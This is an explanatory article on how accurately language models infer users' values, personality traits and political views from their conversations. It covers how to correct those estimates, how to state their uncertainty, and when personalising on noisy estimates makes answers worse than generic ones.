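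On average, 30% of the model's value scores matched the participant's exactly and 64% were within one point on the six-point scale. Random guesses would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time. Always answering 5 would be a harder baseline to beat, because people rate most values in such questionnaires as at least somewhat like them.

Yun and colleagues also showed each participant two charts of their values without revealing which came from the questionnaire and which the model had inferred from their chats. Fifteen of the 20 said the questionnaire's chart represented them better, but they may have recognised their own answers, so the result doesn't measure accuracy alone. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one had misread several questions and another blamed a habit of choosing the middle of the scale.

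### When silence becomes a low score

Many errors came from subjects that participants had never discussed. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6 on the questionnaire, but the model gave him a 2 because the subject hadn't come up. After reading the explanation, he began to doubt his answer: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Another participant rated caring for nature 6 and received a 2, although he had expected his talk about meditation to suggest a connection to nature. The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

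When someone never mentions a value, the system usually doesn't know how important it is to them, but a score of 2 would mean that it is unimportant. For example, if Ruth had asked her assistant about tax deadlines for a year without mentioning her religion, a system that had to score all ten values might record her as indifferent to tradition. Because researchers usually subtract a person's average across all values from each score, several falsely low scores would also make the other values look more important than they are.

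*Value Faces* (2026) describes the same error in pilot tests with conversations between people. When models had to rate every value, they gave artificially low ratings to those that nobody had discussed. The researchers added a "no data" option so that the model could separate a lack of evidence from evidence of opposition. The option is easy to copy, and it also gives the system a list of the values it still lacks evidence about.

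The first participant's change of mind matters for anyone who checks estimates by asking users whether they look right, because a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong score. A system should therefore collect users' own answers before showing them the model's.

### Which values models confuse

Even when a conversation expresses a value, a model may misidentify it. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, July 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The models named the correct value first 68% of the time and included it in their top three 89% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, was right 86% of the time.

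About half of the errors were between neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle, roughly twice as many as the models' general preferences for certain labels would produce. Several confusions ran mostly in one direction:

| Value in the text | Value the models named | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
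| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Models also misclassify security as power more than four times as often as expected from their other errors. This could happen when someone describes taking control of a situation to protect their family.

The most common of these confusions would matter in practice. If Ruth complains that a new clinic won't accept patients from a poorer part of town, she is asking for fair treatment of people she may never meet. A model that labels this benevolence would record it as concern for people close to her, and its later advice about donations might favour her friends and neighbours over a national charity. A system that kept the top three labels would usually retain the correct one.

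Everyday chats are likely to be harder to label than these texts, because the researchers kept only texts for which two other models had agreed on the value, which favours clear examples. Even so, when two people labelled each text independently, they chose the same value only 62% of the time, so some of the model answers counted as errors are reasonable alternative readings. A text can also express a value that its author doesn't hold very strongly.

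Political beliefs are easier to estimate when people state them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had scripted users give a few clear political opinions and then ask the assistant to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. On all three topics with five levels of political identity, every assistant put the users in the correct order. Real people are less consistent than a script and often say nothing about politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) used posts from Reddit and Debate.org and found political signals even in general discussions. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers combined predictions from many of a user's posts and gave more weight to the more confident predictions.

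### Where these estimates are useful

Demographics help predict some beliefs. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, people's profiles explained 24% of the variation in views on admitting immigrants from different ethnic groups. In Chen and colleagues' data, political views explained about 10% of the variation in American attitudes to gender roles. An estimate based on such a relationship is better than assuming everyone is average. If suitable survey data exist, a regression or lookup table is cheaper than a language model, at least as accurate in these tests, and easier to check.

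A language model is more attractive when no survey covers the question. The American results suggest that it can then replace a lookup table for a well-documented population, but this is riskier elsewhere. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that the models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, and understated differences between countries. Adjusted for personal circumstances, average life satisfaction actually ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but most of the models' estimates stayed within half a point of that level.

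Adding a person's own survey answers to a demographic profile can improve predictions, although the gain depends on the task. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compared profiles with and without these answers for predicting Europeans' attitudes to retirement. With demographics alone, predictions moved towards the population average and contained too few wrong answers and "don't knows" on factual questions. Both kinds of profile reproduced the separate links between retirement savings and risk tolerance, planning knowledge and attitude to the future, but only the profiles with survey answers reproduced how these three factors worked together.

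Other results are less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", models that answer as a particular person, on 164 outcomes. Accuracy was .748 for twins given detailed personal data, .746 for twins given only demographics, and .629 for random answers. The detailed data improved the correlation with people's own answers, but the correlation remained modest. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral 4 Small filled in missing survey answers, but did not always beat a simple method based on how similar the questions were in meaning.

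Estimates for groups are easier to defend, because individual errors can cancel out. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared simulated opinion distributions with real ones. When Claude Opus 5.5 had a few examples in the prompt, about 6% of its answers would have had to move to another option to match the opinion surveys, and about 3% to match the results for a set of new questions. That may well be good enough for a first draft of a questionnaire or a rough idea of public opinion. Wang also accepts exploratory rankings of countries, provided that researchers first check the model on each question and have no survey data from comparable countries. Where such data existed, the average of neighbouring countries predicted a country's level much more accurately than the model did.

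Comparisons between smaller groups need to be checked separately, even if the overall distribution is accurate. Chen and colleagues asked which group, by characteristics such as education or country, most often gave answers at the high end of each scale. Sonnet 4.6's single answers gave the wrong group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. On one question about the government's responsibility to provide for people, real answers differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels, while the model's differed by 74. A company that used the model's answers to tailor its messages by education would be responding to a difference that is very small among real people.

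## Improving an estimate and stating its uncertainty

Many of the weak results so far came from a single prompt to a model not trained for the task, so a better procedure might improve them. Changing the prompt or adding runs takes less effort than training, which requires users who have completed a questionnaire. Even a good procedure leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person, and a system that uses the estimate needs an accurate measure of that uncertainty.

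### Trait scores or questionnaire items

An engineer can ask a model for an extraversion score directly, or have the model answer a questionnaire as the user would and calculate the score from the answers. Items such as "is outgoing, sociable" are more concrete than a trait name, and averaging the answers to several items might cancel some errors.

*Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared the two methods on interviews with 102 people, 96 of them men. In one method, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored each trait from 1 to 5; in the other, they answered the ten items of the BFI-10, a personality questionnaire that the participants had also completed. The table shows the difference, in points, between the models' average scores and the participants' average.

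| Trait | GPT-4o, direct score | GPT-4o, from items | GPT-4o mini, direct score | GPT-4o mini, from items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Neuroticism | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Openness | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The researchers conclude that items improve accuracy, but the difference shrank in only seven of the ten comparisons and grew in the other three. The difference also measures only bias, which a team could remove by adding a constant to every score. The direct scores correlated with self-reports at between −.09 and .19, and with 102 people none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

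Popa, Cola and colleagues (2025), in *How effective are Large Language Models (LLMs) at inferring people's personality*, tested this more directly by having models place people in the high or low group on each trait. When GPT-4 answered 50 items instead of giving direct scores, its average accuracy rose from 53% to 56% for 250 Facebook users but fell from 58% to 53% for about 2,400 student essays. Mixtral, an open model, did worse with the items than with direct scores on both datasets. Always choosing the more common group would have been right about 60% of the time for the Facebook users, more often than any combination of model and prompt in the study.

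One likely reason items don't help more is that a model answers all 50 from the same impression of the user. If that impression is wrong, the answers err in the same direction, so averaging can't cancel the errors.

### Simple and detailed prompts

Longer instructions have a clearer effect, though not always a good one. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (November 2025), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had five models decide whether student essays, Facebook posts and Reddit comments showed each Big Five trait. The simple prompt only named the trait, while the detailed prompt added a description, typical behaviours and lists of adjectives.

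The detailed prompt made the answers easier to use. Phi-3, a small open model, failed to return a valid 0 or 1 for more than 80% of the essays with the simple prompt, but for none with the detailed one. On the Reddit comments, however, the detailed prompt raised Llama 3.1's share of invalid answers from about 0.4% to 2%.

Accuracy improved much less. The researchers looked for an F1 score of at least 0.5 both for texts that showed the trait and for texts that didn't. (F1 combines the share of relevant texts a model identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct.) Only 6 of 75 tests with the simple prompt and 7 of 60 with the detailed prompt met this modest standard. GPT-4 received only the simple prompt, so the study doesn't show how the detailed prompt would have affected the strongest model.

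The detailed prompt also made models more likely to answer 1, meaning that a trait was present. Its wording may be partly responsible, because it described the signs of a 1 at length but gave only adjectives for a 0. If an engineer's prompt lists fifteen signs of extraversion and three of introversion, most people's chats will match more of the signs of extraversion. The bias helped in one case, where Mistral had too rarely found agreeableness in the Facebook posts. With the detailed prompt, it produced the most balanced result in the study, with F1 scores of about 0.6 for both answers.

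In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025), Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning had little effect. GPT-4.1 mini's correlation went from .25 to .24 for conscientiousness and from .07 to −.01 for neuroticism.

Asking the user a better question may improve an estimate more than giving the model better instructions. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, writing tasks designed to bring out a particular trait led to better estimates than generic tasks, because people's answers contained more relevant information. Models trained to predict ratings of the answers themselves achieved an average correlation of .83. The models could evidently learn to judge what a text expressed, so much of the remaining error probably comes from differences between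 what people write and how they see themselves.

### Averaging over runs and models

Averaging several runs reduces random variation, because high and low estimates partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that all the runs share. If one run puts Ruth's extraversion at 2.5 and another at 3.5, the average of many runs might settle at 3.0. That is still two points below her own score of 5.0, because the model mistakes the party she skipped for a habit in every run.

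The gain depends on repeatability. If R is the repeatability of a single run and r its correlation with the reference score, the average of k runs has a correlation of

r / √(R + (1 − R)/k)

The table applies this formula to a model whose single runs correlate with self-reports at .20.

| Repeatability of one run | Three runs | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .27 | .33 | .37 |
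| .60 | .23 | .25 | .26 |
| .90 | .21 | .21 | .21 |

Three runs are therefore worthwhile when a model's estimates vary a lot from run to run, as Copilot's did for the less visible traits in LinkedIn profiles. Extra runs are almost a waste of money when repeatability is .90, as it was for Gemini on the Italian Facebook posts.

Averaging different models can also remove errors that only one of them makes. Wright and colleagues got their best agreement this way in the study of streams of thought and video diaries. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. In the study of 102 interviews, GPT-4o's direct neuroticism scores were off by 0.99 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by 0.85, in the same direction. Averaging the two would leave a bias of 0.92.

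### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same people

The October 2026 interview study is the most recent to compare prompting and fine-tuning on the same people. Zhu and colleagues reached correlations of at most .16 by prompting GPT-5 mini and up to .72 by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini, but the fine-tuned model may have partly learned to recognise which of five groups a participant came from (see the section on interviews).

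Fine-tuning barely helped in the same group's 2025 comparison, which used the same interviews, and this is another reason for caution. Zhu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Correlations ranged from −.13 to .16 for Llama 3.1 8B and from −.10 to .26 for RoBERTa, compared with .02 to .25 for GPT-4.1 mini with prompting alone. RoBERTa's correlation for conscientiousness fell from .22 to .14 to −.10 as the researchers added more parameters. The number of added parameters should not matter that much, so chance probably explains much of the variation.

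Results from a regression on numerical summaries of the transcripts differed just as much between the two studies. The regression reached at most .11 for conscientiousness in 2025, but up to .58 in 2026 with newer summaries. A team that reads only one of these papers could misjudge what training achieves.

Small test groups add to the uncertainty. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini's correlation of .42 for neuroticism comes from about 104 people, so its 95% interval runs from .25 to .57. For extraversion, one of the two training runs gave a correlation of .17, with an interval that includes zero.

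These results don't show whether the gains would carry over to new groups of people. The October results come from a random fifth of the same participants, so the training and test data came from the same groups. A stricter test would train the model on four of the original studies and test it on the fifth. If the correlation for conscientiousness stayed near .7 among firefighters when the model was trained on students and patients, the model would have learned something general about personality.

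*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (2025) found that a network trained on numerical summaries of PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments with personality scores, clearly outperformed an untrained language model. But *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), a thesis by one of the dataset's creators, reports selection biases and confounders in PANDORA that affect models' performance and validity. For example, if people who share their test results differ from other Reddit users, a model may learn patterns that don't hold outside that group.

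### Correcting and shrinking the estimates

A much simpler form of training needs only a few hundred users with questionnaire scores and leaves the language model alone. It corrects the average of the estimates and applies shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the population average in proportion to its unreliability:

new estimate = average reference score + w × (old estimate − average estimate)

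The best weight w is the correlation between estimates and reference scores, multiplied by the SD of the reference scores and divided by the SD of the estimates.

Suppose users' own extraversion scores average 4.4 with an SD of 1.4, the model's estimates average 4.0 with an SD of 1.0, and the two correlate at .30. The weight is then 0.30 × 1.4 / 1.0 = 0.42. Ruth's estimate of 2.5 becomes 4.4 + 0.42 × (2.5 − 4.0) = 3.8, which reduces the error from 2.5 points to 1.2. The new estimate is still very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, its 95% range runs from about 1.2 to 6.4, which is most of the 1 to 7 scale.

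Shrinkage reduces error on average but makes some users' estimates worse. For example, a correct estimate of 2.5 would become an incorrect 3.8. Shrinkage also leaves the ranking of users unchanged. The seven-hypothesis method for shoppers similarly pulled estimates towards published averages.

The weight is uncertain when the sample is small. With 100 users, an observed correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval of .11 to .47. A single correction may also suit some groups better than others. In the study of 102 interviews, GPT-4o's average error for openness was 0.32 points among people without depressive symptoms and 0.61 among the smaller group with at least one symptom.

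### The model's own confidence

The easiest way to get a figure for uncertainty is to ask the model how sure it is. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, did this for personality scores from written texts. The scores correlated with self-reports at up to .29, but the model's stated confidence bore little relation to their accuracy. Asking for a confidence rating also changed the scores slightly and did not always improve them.

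*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on facts about populations. In a typical question, a model had to estimate the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness and give a 95% interval. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value, should have been 95%, but it ranged from 9% to 44% across eleven models. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 10%. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve coverage. These questions concerned groups, so the exact figures may not apply to estimates about individuals, and later models may do better. Still, a product should not show users a model's stated range without checking its coverage.

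### Spread over repeated runs

Running the model ten times and reporting the spread shows only how much its estimates vary between runs. The spread seems more objective than the model's self-assessment because it is based on behaviour, but it will be zero if the model misjudges a user in the same way every time.

A 95% range based on how much a model's estimates vary between runs can be far too narrow. Suppose reference scores on a five-point scale have an SD of 0.8, and a model's estimates have the same mean, an SD of 0.6, a repeatability of .90 and a correlation of .30 with the reference scores. The SD between runs for the same person is 0.6 × √0.1 = 0.19, so the range would extend 0.37 points either side of the estimate. But the typical error is √(0.6² + 0.8² − 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.84 points, so the range would contain the reference score only 34% of the time.

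Averaging more runs makes this worse. With ten runs, the range shrinks to about a third of its width, or 0.12 points either side, but the typical error only falls from 0.84 to 0.82, so coverage drops to about 11%.

An estimate that varies widely between runs, for example from 2 to 4, can't be very reliable. But getting similar estimates each time doesn't show that they are accurate.

### Bayesian updating

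In Bayesian updating, a system starts with a prior, a best guess that comes with a stated uncertainty, and revises both as evidence arrives. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI YOU Town*, use it in AI YOU, a prototype from July 2026 that builds "digital twins" of users from their conversations. The system keeps a 22-field profile of each user, including the Big Five on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model reads the conversation and returns a trait score with a confidence between 0 and 1, which the system turns into a variance (the square of the SD):

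observation variance = max(0.001, 1 − confidence)

The system then averages the prior and the new observation, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance.

Suppose the prior for extraversion is 0.50 with a variance of 0.04, and the model reports 0.80 with a confidence of 0.9. The prior's precision is 1/0.04 = 25. The observation's variance is 0.1, so its precision is 10. The new estimate is

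(25 × 0.50 + 10 × 0.80) / 35 = 0.586

The new variance is 1/35, which gives an SD of 0.17 and a 95% range of 0.25 to 0.92. With a single observation, this calculation is the same as shrinkage. The estimate moves 29% of the way (10/35) from the prior to the observation.

Whether 29% is the right weight depends on how accurate the observations are. If each observation is the true score plus random error, the correct weight is the square of the correlation between observations and true scores, so 29% would require a correlation of about .53. With a correlation of .30, the estimate should move only 9% of the way, to 0.527. The rule doesn't ensure that a confidence of 0.9 matches the model's actual accuracy, and the evidence on stated confidence suggests that it often won't. At full confidence, a single observation would move the estimate to 0.79. A team with reference scores can avoid this problem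 by measuring the variance of the model's errors and using that instead of the stated confidence.

The rule also assumes that every observation is new evidence. If the system counts the same observation five times, the calculation becomes

(25 × 0.50 + 50 × 0.80) / 75 = 0.70

The SD falls to 0.12 and the 95% range narrows to 0.47–0.93. The system's estimate that the user is outgoing has become much more certain, even though the system has no new information about the user.

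A real product could easily count the same remark more than once. AI YOU's estimator reads the dialogue history and retrieved memories as well as the latest message. If the system updates its estimate after each message, an early remark can influence every later observation. Ruth might mention the office party once, and the system would count it again each time she asks about a spreadsheet.

Two remedies are to count each message only once or to discount overlapping evidence. For example, if the errors of five observations correlate at 0.8 with each other, discounting treats the five as only 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 independent observations, and the estimate in the example falls from 0.70 to 0.60.

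### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of a range from errors that a team has actually measured. The simplest version needs a calibration group, people with reference scores whom the team did not use to train the estimator. For 90% coverage with 99 people, the steps are:

1. Estimate each person's score and record the distance from their reference score.
2. Sort the 99 distances from smallest to largest.
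3. Take the 90th distance, say 1.3 points.
4. Give every new user a range of 1.3 points either side of their estimate.

On average, at least 90% of such ranges will contain the new user's reference score. The method works even if the distribution isn't normal or the model is poor, as long as new users are like the calibration group. If a company calibrates on volunteers who enjoy personality tests, or later switches to a different language model, the guarantee doesn't apply.

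Hobor and colleagues used a version that divides each error by the width of the model's interval, so the final range is wider for questions where the model gave a wider interval. They calibrated on 30% of the answers and tested on the rest. Coverage had been between 9% and 44%, and it rose to near 95% for most combinations of model, effort level and dataset.

The method needs a slight adjustment for whole-number ratings. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds a range from the probabilities that a model assigns to each rating from 1 to 5. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) does this for several models, and uses ranges rather than sets of separate values because ratings have an order. For a personality item, a set containing 1 and 4 but neither 2 nor 3 would be hard to interpret. Both papers deal with models that grade texts, but the method would work the same way for questionnaire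 answers.

The guarantee is an average over all users, so it can hold even when the ranges consistently miss particular people. Suppose a system ignores the profile and estimates everyone's extraversion as the population average plus or minus 1.64 SD. If scores are normally distributed, this range covers 90% of people, as promised, but it always misses the most introverted 5% and the most extraverted 5%.

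### AI YOU on two datasets

Lin and colleagues tested AI YOU on 483 PANDORA texts, each with five trait scores, and on 2,466 student essays. They compared it with a direct prompt to the same models. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right. To produce the prediction sets, the researchers divided the 0–1 scale into bins and used conformal prediction with a target coverage of 90%.

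| Dataset and model | MAE, direct / AI YOU | Calibration error, direct / AI YOU | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDORA, GPT-5.4 | .268 / .265 | .109 / .071 | 97.6% | 2.90 bins |
| PANDORA, Qwen-3.6-Max | .278 / .269 | .123 / .082 | 95.8% | 2.74 bins |
| PANDORA, OLMo-3-7B | .278 / .270 | .275 / .196 | 94.6% | 2.68 bins |
| Essays, GPT-5.4 | .451 / .438 | .326 / .214 | 94.4% | 2.28 bins |
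| Essays, Qwen-3.6-Max | .469 / .448 | .358 / .232 | 93.6% | 2.42 bins |
| Essays, OLMo-3-7B | .473 / .454 | .375 / .251 | 92.1% | 2.57 bins |

AI YOU reduced calibration error by about a third in every row, which is its strongest result. Its improvements in mean absolute error (MAE) are small, as the researchers acknowledge. They present it as a better way to represent uncertainty rather than a more accurate estimator.

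Even so, the errors look poor compared with those from giving everyone the same answer, a baseline the paper doesn't include. The essay labels are only high or low, coded as 1 and 0, and about half the writers are in each group. Answering 0.5 for everyone would give a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of .50. AI YOU's errors were between .479 and .497, and those of the direct prompts were between .491 and .519. On PANDORA, if the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always answering 0.5 would give an MAE of .25, lower than any in the table. The real scores may be spread differently, so the errors still need to be compared with those from always answering the average score.

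The experiment also couldn't test how well AI YOU accumulates evidence, because it presented each text as a single-message conversation. The Bayesian step therefore did little except pull estimates towards the prior. Removing it raised OLMo's MAE by .004 on PANDORA and .008 on the essays. But removing the conformal step also raised MAE, by .002 and .005, although that step should add prediction sets without changing the estimates. Some of these small differences may therefore be noise.

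The Bayesian step seemed to improve the prediction sets. With it, OLMo's sets for PANDORA were smaller (2.68 bins instead of 2.93) and contained the right bin more often (94.6% instead of 91.7%).

### When high coverage means little

A system can always reach high coverage by making its ranges wide enough. A range from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale has 100% coverage but contains no information. AI YOU reports 97.6% coverage on PANDORA, which is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state how many bins there were. Its prediction sets contained 2.90 bins on average, which would narrow the estimate considerably if there were ten bins. If there were only three, randomly chosen sets of that average size would already have about 97% coverage.

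The essay results are easier to judge because only two answers were possible, high or low. A set that always listed both would have 100% coverage and a size of 2. AI YOU's sets averaged 2.28 to 2.57 bins and still missed the right answer 6% to 8% of the time.

A system can also have low calibration error without telling one user from another. If it gave every essay writer a 50% chance of being high on each trait, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, because about half of them are.

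Anyone who reports coverage should therefore also give the average width of the ranges, the number of possible values, and the width of a range that has the same coverage but ignores the profile. The last width is needed for comparison because an estimate that correlates at .30 with self-reports narrows the range by only about 5%, as the earlier conversion showed. They should also report coverage separately for the lowest and highest quarters of users, describe the calibration group, and give the date and model version of the calibration.

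## How estimation error changes a personalised output

An uncertain estimate can still improve an answer if the system doesn't adapt the answer too strongly. A small mathematical model shows how much adaptation is too much. Real preferences are messier, so the model is only an illustration, but it explains how a system with genuine information about its users can give them worse answers than generic ones.

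### The loss from acting on an estimate

Suppose a trait has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across users, so a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. Suppose also that answers can be placed on the same scale, and that the ideal answer's position equals the user's trait score, so someone at 0.5 should ideally get an answer at 0.5. The loss is the squared distance between the answer a user gets and the ideal one.

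A generic answer is at 0 for everyone. Its average loss is the average squared trait score, which is 1. A personalised answer is wherever the estimate puts it. If the estimates have a mean of 0, an SD (or spread) of s and a correlation of r with the trait, the average loss is

average of (estimate − trait)² = 1 + s² − 2rs

The s² term is the loss added by moving answers away from the generic one, and the 2rs term is the loss removed because those moves tend to be in the right direction. Personalising beats the generic answer only if s² is smaller than 2rs, that is, if s is below 2r. When estimates vary as much as the trait itself (s = 1), the correlation must therefore exceed 0.5, which is the condition given earlier. The loss is smallest when s = r, where it equals 1 − r².

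| Correlation r | Loss at full spread (s = 1) | Largest spread without harm (2r) | Loss at the best spread (s = r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 0.51 |

At the correlations typical of estimates from posts and everyday chats, about .1 to .3, personalising can remove at most 1–9% of the loss. Taking the estimates at face value increases the loss by 40–80%.

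This is the earlier formula for squared error, in SD units. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) use it for models of river flow in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*. They point out that a model tuned to minimise squared error will underestimate floods and overestimate low water, because the error is smallest when the spread of the estimates is r times the true spread. Likewise, a system that personalises optimally by this measure will give very outgoing users answers only slightly livelier than the generic one.

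Ruth's birthday party illustrates the effect on one person, using the earlier extraversion average of 4.4 and SD of 1.4 and assuming that the ideal party has 12 guests for an average user and six more for each SD above average. Ruth's own score of 5.0 implies about 15 guests. The model's estimate of 2.5 implies four, and the shrunken estimate of 3.8 implies nine. The generic 12 would have been closest, because the model's estimate was on the wrong side of the mean and shrinkage only moves an estimate towards the mean, not past it.

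### From the trait to the preference

The number of guests Ruth wants depends only partly on her extraversion, so a good answer also depends on how well the trait predicts the preference. Let q be the correlation between the trait and the preference. If the estimate is related to the preference only through the trait, the correlation between the estimate and the preference is rq.

With r = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the product is 0.06. The best possible loss is 1 − 0.06² = 0.996, and the estimate puts about 52% of people on the correct side of the average preference. Even a perfect trait score (r = 1) would only lower the loss to 0.96.

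The limit on how far a system can safely adapt also becomes much tighter, at 2 × 0.06 = 0.12. Suppose an engineer correctly shrinks the trait estimates to a spread of 0.3, then adapts answers as though the trait were the preference, without shrinking them further for the link between the two. The loss is 1 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.06 × 0.3 = 1.05, slightly worse than the generic answer.

The condition about other information is strong. Without it, correlations of 0.3 and 0.2 would be compatible with any correlation between estimate and preference from about −0.87 to 0.99. The condition fails whenever the profile contains direct evidence of the preference. If Ruth had mentioned her dance class to the assistant, a model could predict that she wants a dance floor without estimating her extraversion. Something like this may have happened with the Amazon shoppers, whose inferred personas improved predictions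 of clicks although the trait scores were close to useless. This gives system designers a reason to estimate the preference itself wherever the profile allows.

### Labels and the cost of a mismatch

Many systems reduce the estimate to a label such as "introverted". Suppose a label is correct with probability p, a matching answer is better than the generic one by some gain, and a mismatched answer is worse by some cost. Personalising helps on average only if

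cost / gain < p / (1 − p)

At r = 0.3, a high or low label is correct about 60% of the time, so personalising is worse than a generic answer on average if a mismatch does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a match does good. For example, if a match saves Ruth one follow-up message and a mismatch adds two, personalising saves her an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 messages, and she would be better off with the generic answer. The limit rises to 3 times at 75% accuracy and falls to 1.08 times at the 52% from the two-link example.

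The ratio of the loss from a mismatch to the gain from a match depends partly on how strongly the answer changes. If the two kinds of user are at +1 and −1, and the answer moves a distance d from the midpoint towards the labelled side, a match reduces the squared distance to the user by 2d − d² and a mismatch increases it by 2d + d². When the answer moves all the way (d = 1), the loss is three times the gain, so labels must be right 75% of the time to break even. When labels are right 60% of the time, personalising still helps if d is below 0.4. A change that small might mean adding a quiet dinner to the generic list of ideas rather than replacing the list.

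The effect of estimation errors also depends on how common each kind of user is. Suppose 20 of every 100 users want a big party, the other 80 want a quiet dinner, and the system labels 75% of each group correctly. It will put the "big party" label on 15 of the 20 who want one and 20 of the 80 who don't, so only 43% of the people with that label want a big party. If a wrong suggestion does as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy is to ignore the label and suggest a quiet dinner to everybody.

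*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) formally analyses how measurement errors affect a majority and a minority with different preferences. When the measurement is pure noise, a system designed to maximise its users' welfare gives everyone the majority option, and the minority gets nothing it wants. If the errors are symmetric between the groups, minority members are never more likely than majority members to get a suitable answer. They can be more likely to get one if the errors are asymmetric. For example, if the measurement identifies every member of a 10% minority but also mistakes an equal number of majority members for minority members, the system can give suitable answers to the whole minority and 89% of the majority.

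One of Haupt's theorems is too strong, because an inequality in its proof points the wrong way. It states that under symmetric error, the number of people offered the minority option is never larger than the minority itself. But if 20 of 100 users wanted a big party and the party label were correct for 90% of both groups, the system would be right to act on the label. It would then suggest a big party to 26 people, 18 who want one and eight who don't. Whether noise pushes a system towards majority tastes therefore depends on how much noise there is.

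Even when personalisation works on average, its costs can cancel the benefit. *HB-PVI* (2026) tested an activity-recognition method that could buy labelled examples from each person to adapt to them. At the assumed prices for labelling, computation and possible harm, one more label was not worth its cost for any participant, and the method used the population model for everyone. Adapting to everyone was better only in a minority of settings, where labels were very cheap and the penalty for harm was low.

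### Which errors average out

Random error varies unpredictably from user to user. Shared bias moves everyone's estimate in the same direction, while group bias differs between groups, for instance by making women's scores too low and men's too high. Errors of the same size are equally harmful to the person reading the answer, whichever kind they are. The table assumes an error of 0.3 SD, unrelated to the trait or to the rest of the estimate, and two groups of equal size.

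| Error | Average over all users | Comparison of the two groups | Added loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with an SD of 0.3 | Correct | Correct | 0.09 |
| Everyone 0.3 too high | 0.3 too high | Correct | 0.09 |
| One group 0.3 too high, the other 0.3 too low | Correct | Wrong by 0.6 | 0.09 |

At r = 0.3, an added loss of 0.09 would cancel the entire gain from the best use of an estimate. Random errors average out in a report on a million users, but each user still gets an answer based on their own estimate, including its error.

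A shared bias never cancels out, but it is the easiest error to remove, because a team that knows its size can subtract it from every score. Leaving it in can greatly increase the loss. In the chatbot experiment, GPT-4 underestimated conscientiousness by about one point on a five-point scale. If people's scores had an SD of 0.8, that bias alone would add (1.0/0.8)² = 1.56 to the loss, which is more than the total loss of the generic answer.

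Error that differs by group is harder to notice because the overall average looks right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which a model's answers stand in for people's. The answers are slightly too high for one political group and too low by the same amount for the other, so the errors average zero, but a regression comparing the groups is off by the full difference between the two errors. One overall correction can't fix this, so a team needs reference scores from both groups. Such errors occur in personality estimates from Facebook posts, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 missed the higher neuroticism that women reported on questionnaires.

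### Attenuation in later analyses

A company may also use estimated traits to learn about its users, for example by testing whether extraverted users rate playful answers more highly. The usual method is a regression of the ratings on the estimates, whose slope describes how much the rating rises per unit of extraversion. Random error in the estimates distorts that slope. Under classical error, in which the estimate is the true score plus unrelated noise, the slope shrinks towards zero:

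slope found = true slope × trait variance / (trait variance + noise variance)

When the noise in the trait estimates has the same variance as the trait itself, the estimated effect is half the true effect. Random noise in the outcome is less of a problem because it makes the slope less precise without biasing it.

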